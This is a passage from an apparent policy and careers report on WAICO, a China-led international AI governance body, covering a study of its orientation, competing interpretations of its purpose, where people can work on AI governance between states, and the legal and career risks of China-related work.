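The risk also depends on what a country adopts. Basu mentions allegations of back doors in Chinese infrastructure. A foreign supplier can also stop maintaining a data centre, but it cannot withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded. Some governments may think American technology is more likely to be withdrawn suddenly, since US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models caused major disruption for foreign users in the summer of 2026. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that open weights leave Chinese developers little power to charge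 for their models. China may therefore gain many users but little profit.

On all three routes, China already gets much of the advantage by other means. WAICO might make that advantage easier to obtain or longer-lasting, but Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to create technology governance organizations have not been particularly successful. She does find this offer more attractive than most.

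### A development body or a Global South caucus

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe WAICO as "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address". On this view, developing countries would use it to agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. Forum Macao, a Chinese-led body for cooperation with Portuguese-speaking countries, also says that one of WAICO's aims is a stronger voice for the Global South.

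There seems to be room for such a body. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded arrangements they examined put development at the centre of its agenda. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina says that Chinese offers of access to AI probably matter more in countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world.

But a caucus needs common interests, and China, WAICO's largest member, sells AI while most of the others will be buying it. Costigan says China's claim to be a developing country is becoming harder to sustain as its economic power grows. The other members may agree on training and access but not on export controls, since Kazakhstan belongs to a US-led supply-chain group and Iran does not.

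The development work may not be new either. Blablová describes WAICO as mostly "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". A small country might still prefer working through WAICO to dealing with China one-on-one, because it would have a vote on how WAICO runs its programmes. That vote will give it little influence if China keeps funding and running the projects itself.

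### What Guey and colleagues predicted

Guey and colleagues published their study in June 2026, a month before the signing. They coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions on who may join, what they prioritize and how much machinery they have. To measure priorities, they scored each one's emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

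WAICO scored +2.0, level with a BRICS statement on AI and higher than everything else. The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which the study treats as one case, scored 0.0, GPAI scored −1.0 and the EU's AI Act scored −2.0. The study also rated each body's machinery by counting how many of five things it had: a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear membership. WAICO had one of the five. The study concluded that no existing multilateral body combined a development-led agenda with membership open to all states without a test of values.

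The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so possible scores run from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasized all five would score +1.0 instead of zero. A body that fully emphasized safety and the three added principles could still score +2.0 if it ignored rights (3 − 1 = 2). WAICO's score is therefore compatible with a serious interest in safety.

Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Brazil, which has signed the treaty. That is a reason to check their judgements, which is easier because they published their scores and data. But they did not test whether a second coder would reach the same scores. Changing two of the five scores by half a point each could change a body's total by a full point.

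They also made three predictions, which the list of 37 named signatories makes it possible to check.

*Most members will be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies.* This was right. No G7 or EU country has signed, and 34 of the 37 signatories are not in GPAI.

The claim that WAICO will set no political or values-based condition for membership is right on paper, since the treaty contains no such criteria, but the Council could still reject an applicant for political reasons. GPAI is much stricter. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must commit to the OECD's values, show a record of promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members must also approve the applicant by consensus.

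*WAICO and GPAI will have few members in common.* This was right too. The OECD lists 46 countries and the European Union as members of GPAI, and of these only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have signed WAICO's treaty. If 37 UN members had signed at random, about nine would have been in GPAI.

Guey and colleagues' explanation for this last prediction is less convincing. They say a small overlap would reflect states sorting themselves onto "opposite sides of the field". But 38 of GPAI's 46 countries belong to the OECD, and none of those signed. Three of the other eight (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) did, a higher share than the roughly one quarter of all non-OECD countries that signed. Eight countries are too few to prove much, but there is no sign here that belonging to GPAI discouraged governments from joining WAICO. The small overlap may mostly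 reflect the large number of rich countries in GPAI.

These predictions were also fairly safe, because the authors already knew from press reports which regions the invited countries came from. The three correct predictions support the authors' description of WAICO, but they would probably have been correct whether WAICO was a caucus or an instrument of Chinese influence.

The machinery score has changed more. The treaty supplies a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a definition of membership, which would raise WAICO's score from 1 to 4, the same as GPAI's. Only the budget is missing. But the treaty is not yet in force, so if we count only what is working, WAICO's score has hardly changed since June.

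### Where the readings fit together

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. A single training course could teach Tanzanian officials something useful, introduce them to Chinese suppliers and make their government friendlier to China at the UN. Safety testing could also serve Chinese interests, since Chinese companies would benefit if buyers trusted their models more.

The two readings lead to different predictions when China's interests differ from those of other members. Suppose a WAICO working group found that a leading Chinese model was easy to jailbreak. A body serious about safety would tell its members, even if that hurt Chinese sales, while one that mainly served China might keep quiet. Or suppose most members wanted the matching platform to treat American and European suppliers equally. China could not block the proposal alone in a full Council, so the result would show whether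 the other members were using WAICO for their own purposes.

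## Where people can work on AI governance between states

WAICO has created hardly any jobs open to outsiders, but it has given governments more work. The signatories have to decide whether to ratify, the first members will write the organization's rules, and governments that stayed out will want to know what the members are doing. Most of this work is in ministries, with some at the UN and in research groups.

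### The WAICO Secretariat

As of early December 2026, WAICO seems to have no public vacancies, staff rules or secondment scheme (under which a government lends an official to another body). The people preparing WAICO are presumably Chinese officials, and China's civil service hires only Chinese citizens.

New intergovernmental bodies often borrow their first staff from member governments. If WAICO does this, foreigners will join through their own ministries, and a government that has ratified will have a better claim to a post than one that has only signed. People from non-member states may be unable to join at first. Magliveras mentions no rule on the nationality of staff, so the Council could open recruitment to everyone later.

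Anyone offered an early post at WAICO should ask who pays the salary, how long the contract lasts and whether staff have legal immunity for official acts. UN staff have it under treaties. WAICO staff would normally get it through an agreement with China, the host country, but no such agreement seems to be public.

### Foreign and digital ministries

Ministries are currently the best place to influence WAICO. An official in a signatory state might write the advice on ratification, estimate the annual contribution or draft comments on the Council's rules of procedure. Officials who do this work are usually civil servants and citizens of the state, although some ministries hire advisers on contract.

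The right ministry to work in varies by country. Togo sent its minister of digital transformation to sign and Brunei sent its minister of transport and infocommunications, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister of management and innovation in public services, represented the country at the July ceremony. A Brazilian who wants to work on WAICO therefore has reason to look beyond the foreign ministry.

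One early task will be to check China's claims about the consequences of joining. Xinhua reported in July that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on its AI development. The first claim may be true of the treaty, but the US State Department's draft letter suggests that Washington could impose consequences of its own.

Foreigners can reach some of this work through development agencies. The World Bank's *Senior AI Specialist* (2026) was a post advising governments on national AI strategies and risk-based oversight. The *Senior Programme Specialist* (2026) at UNITAR, the UN's training institute in Geneva, was a renewable one-year job coordinating courses and country projects on digital government. Both senior posts have closed.

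Non-member governments need people too, mainly to follow what WAICO does and to make competing offers to the same countries. This work suits China analysts and development specialists, but it is generally limited to citizens and often requires a security clearance.

### The UN and its hiring

Members of the Scientific Panel serve three-year terms without pay, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* has closed. Most of the paid work is in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which the UN set up in January 2025 to advise its leaders on technology and deal with governments, companies and civil society.

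ODET has been hiring on a small scale. *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)* (2025), a mid-career post, closed in December 2025. *Programme Management Officer, Partnerships*, one grade lower, closed in January, and *Associate Programme Management Officer* (2026), an entry-level post, closed in March. Entry-level posts at the UN usually still require a master's degree and about two years' experience.

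People can also work for the Lab through UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects for other bodies, which has an agreement to run the Lab's operations and recruits for it separately. ODET also uses consultants. One role advertised by the United Nations required a master's degree and involved tracking developments in AI and writing background notes for senior officials.

Younger candidates can apply through the Junior Professional Officer scheme, in which governments pay for UN posts, usually for their own citizens. Germany's employment agency listed the United Nations' *JPO in Programme Management (Digital Cooperation & Technology)* (2026), a two-year job at ODET in New York that could be extended by a year. Applicants needed two years' work experience.

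Job prospects across the UN are poor. The UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026, and its 2026 regular budget was about 7% smaller than the year before, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026). In July, Guy Ryder, the under-secretary-general for policy, said that the secretary-general planned no further job cuts, but he called the funding outlook very uncertain (La Télé, *L'ONU ne prévoit pas de nouvelles coupes d'emplois, mais n'exclut rien*, 2026). By October, the proposed 2027 budget was another $40.8 million lower and included plans to abolish or downgrade more posts, according to *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (Global Issues, 2026).

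Cuts also make the remaining vacancies harder to get. Hiring notices at the UN Development Programme (UNDP) sort applicants into tiers, with staff who are losing their posts in 2026 first and outside candidates last. A vacancy on a public job board may be closed to the public, so it helps to check the tier before writing an application.

An ODET contract that depends on the Global Dialogue could also end soon after May 2027, when the Dialogue's mandate runs out.

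### The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU

The OECD hires mainly citizens of its member states, so an American or a German can apply to work on GPAI, but a Kenyan usually can't. The work suits economists and policy analysts who like comparing what governments do.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helps governments assess whether their laws, skills and institutions are ready for AI. WAICO has promised to do similar work, so experience at UNESCO would transfer well. The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, which makes it a risky choice for an American.

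People can influence standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) without working there. Governments, companies and universities send delegates to its study groups, who write most of the technical proposals. Someone attending those meetings would also learn a lot about whether WAICO's members are coordinating on standards.

### National AI safety institutes

These institutes are the natural employers for people who test models. A typical job is to find out whether a new model helps users write malware or make a pathogen, and whether its safeguards hold up when someone tries to break them. WAICO has no testing programme, so it can't yet compete for these people.

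Eligibility often depends on citizenship or residence. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's rules on the most capable models, normally hires EU citizens. British posts involve security vetting, and departments normally expect about five years' UK residence for the common Security Check level. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department and mostly employs US citizens.

### Research centres and unofficial dialogues

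Shanghai and Beijing already have some jobs in fields close to WAICO's that foreigners can apply for. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, launched at WAIC 2025, is probably the employer whose work is closest to WAICO's. *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) reports that the center has published an AI governance index covering 40 economies, started a journal and helped found a UN-supported network for AI capacity building. Its advisory board has a Chinese and an American co-chair. The center has also launched a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South.

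Researchers at the centre will probably have limited independence. Wu's *World AI Conference* (2026) quotes Fudan's vice president, Chen Zhimin, telling the state broadcaster CGTN that the centre's reports would "showcase the perspective and stands of China and the Global South". That is a reasonable aim for a Chinese centre, but a scholar whose findings embarrassed the government might have trouble publishing them there.

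Other employers in China offer more technical or administrative work. Shanghai AI Lab advertised for specialists in trustworthy AI, among other fields (Shanghai government, *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent*, 2025). ShanghaiTech University invited applications to a think tank on AI, sustainable development and global governance (Shanghai government, *ShanghaiTech University recruiting global research talent*, 2025). The College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing has sought staff for international exchange, generally with a postgraduate degree (Tsinghua University, *Educational Staff Recruitment*).

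Concordia AI needs people who can explain Chinese policy to foreigners and foreign safety research to Chinese readers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are invitation-only meetings of senior scientists, mostly from China and the West, so a junior person would have to join the staff who organize them, prepare papers and interpret. The Simon Institute in Geneva works with diplomats on AI at the UN. Carnegie offers one-year junior fellowships to recent graduates nominated by their universities.

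A research sprint is a quicker way to find out whether the work suits you. In April 2026, about 60 people, including graduate students, spent two days analysing arms control data at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. One team later published a short study of why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them.

### What the work calls for

| Skill | A task that needs it |
|---|---|
| Treaty drafting | Write a Council rule on abstentions, so that a few members cannot decide for everyone |
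| Technical standards | Draft an ITU proposal on how suppliers should report model tests |
| Model evaluation | Check whether a cheap open-weight model keeps its safeguards in Swahili |
| Mandarin | Compare the Chinese and English drafts of a decision and catch differences in meaning |
| Knowledge of developing countries' needs | Find out whether a ministry has the servers, staff and local data to run a model before it buys one |

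The ability to help a small delegation read a draft budget is easy to undervalue, but someone who has it might be more useful than another author of AI principles. At the Fudan forum during WAIC 2026, the Cambodian researcher Chuor Porchourng listed weak infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and a shortage of good local-language material as obstacles. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, from a digital university in Senegal, wanted developing countries to become better negotiators first.

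Few people have all five skills. Learning Mandarin takes years, so it makes most sense for someone who expects to use it regularly. In a few months, a lawyer can learn enough about model testing to ask good questions.

### What China-related work can cost

**Security clearance.** American officials decide on clearances under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (2017), which doesn't bar people who have worked in China. Officials consider whether an applicant's foreign contacts or money could expose them to pressure, which country is involved, and whether the applicant has served foreign interests in ways that conflict with American security. They resolve doubts against the applicant. A semester studying Mandarin in Beijing is therefore much easier to explain than two years of paid work for a body that China hosts and may largely fund.

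US federal employees can transfer to an international organization and keep a right to return to their old agency only if the United States takes part in that organization, so they can't do this with WAICO.

**Sanctions.** SESEC lists Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba as members of WAICO. US sanctions apply to American citizens wherever they live and forbid most services to Iran. The Iran rules make an exception for the official business of certain named organizations, such as the UN and the World Bank, but nobody has announced one for WAICO. An American who ran a WAICO course for Iranian officials could therefore break the law. Europeans face fewer restrictions, but they would still need to check EU rules before giving technical help to Russian or Belarusian bodies. People considering this work should get legal advice before signing a contract.

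**Speaking freely.** International civil servants everywhere accept limits on what they say in public. Those who work in China must also consider Chinese law. The revised Anti-Espionage Law of 2023 covers documents and data that concern national security, a category that the authorities can interpret broadly. Rules from 2021 also restrict sharing undisclosed flaws in network products with foreign organizations other than the supplier. It isn't clear whether a way of jailbreaking an AI model counts as such a flaw, so a tester in Shanghai who reported one abroad could be taking a legal risk.

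**A body that stays small**

In *Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements. They found no significant link between a treaty's design, such as how intrusive its inspections are, and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. They suspect domestic politics explains these failures, though their data can't show this. They also cite UN records showing that 25 signatories of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty have still not ratified it.

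Arms control is an imperfect comparison, because WAICO asks much less of its members. That makes ratification easier, but it also gives parliaments little reason to hurry. For someone considering a job at WAICO, parliamentary votes matter more than new signatures.

### Whether to engage at all

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, treats China-related AI governance as a separate career path. It argues mainly that China will help shape advanced AI, so people who understand the country well could be very useful. WAICO strengthens this argument a little, because its first rules may leave out safety if nobody who cares about safety helps to write them.

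However, a junior employee is unlikely to change what a Chinese-led organization does, and a well-known foreign employee could make it look more independent than it is. Working with China can also limit a person's later career options. Someone can move fairly easily from a Western government to a research dialogue with China, but moving the other way is much harder.

For most people outside the member states, working on WAICO from a ministry, the UN or a research group seems better than working for it, because they would keep most of the influence and avoid most of the drawbacks. This could change if the Secretariat recruits openly and lets its staff publish unwelcome findings. The tradeoff is different for officials from member states, because their governments already have a stake in the organization.

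### Three invented cases

**A Kenyan digital-ministry official**, aged 34, has a law degree and works on technology procurement in Nairobi. Kenyan law normally requires the National Assembly to consider the Agreement before Kenya can ratify it. Her best option is to stay in her job and offer to prepare the ratification papers, which could set out what Kenya wants from WAICO, such as the right to see suppliers' test results. She will also hear from industry. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa Endorses New Global AI Cooperation Platform* reports that an African technology confederation has already welcomed WAICO as an opportunity for the continent.

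She could also apply for Fudan's visiting programme or for UN work in Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is based. UNEP's chief digital officer told CGTN that it was ready to get involved with WAICO. She would risk little by taking a secondment to Shanghai if her employer in Nairobi kept her post open, though a long stay paid for by China might hurt her chances with American-funded projects. The OECD is mostly closed to her anyway.

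She should seek a secondment if Kenya ratifies and the Council adopts proper staff rules. If parliament shelves the treaty, her WAICO expertise will lose much of its value, and she should move towards the UN or Kenya's work with the AI safety institutes. If the United States demanded that Kenya choose sides, she would become more useful in the ministry, and a posting in Shanghai would become riskier.

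**An American graduate who wants a government career**, aged 23, with some Mandarin and a background in international relations, can apply to the State Department, the Commerce Department or a Washington think tank. He can also try for a Carnegie fellowship if his university takes part. He could improve his Mandarin in Taiwan, which would probably raise fewer questions than a long stay in mainland China. If he goes to the mainland, he should keep a record of his dates, his close contacts and who paid.

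Someone who wants a government job that requires a security clearance would do better to seek it before working at WAICO or a Chinese state laboratory. Working at either first might not rule out a clearance, but it could delay the application or cause it to fail, since the applicant would have no record of government service to weigh against it. Starting in government also keeps more options open, because former officials often join unofficial dialogues later.

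If the United States became an observer at WAICO, he should look for a post on the American delegation. A salary from WAICO itself would still be hard to explain. It would matter more to him if the US–China channel on AI incidents added staff than if more countries signed the Agreement.

**A European model evaluator**, 29 and German, has spent three years testing language models for a company in Berlin. The EU's AI Office is the obvious employer. She also has enough experience for a German-funded post at ODET if another one opens, although she would do less testing there. She may have to wait to join the British institute because she has never lived in the UK.

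She can download Chinese open-weight models in Berlin and test them for a ministry in Senegal or Serbia, and she would be freer to publish the results than if she moved to China. A job at the Shanghai AI Laboratory would teach her more about how Chinese developers work, but it could complicate later vetting in Europe and limit what she can disclose. A short visit or a joint paper would give her some of the same knowledge with less risk of either problem.

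She should wait for news of a WAICO working group on model testing. A fixed-term contract would be worth considering if the group invited outside evaluators and published results that hurt Chinese suppliers. If it kept its results secret, she would do more good in Berlin.
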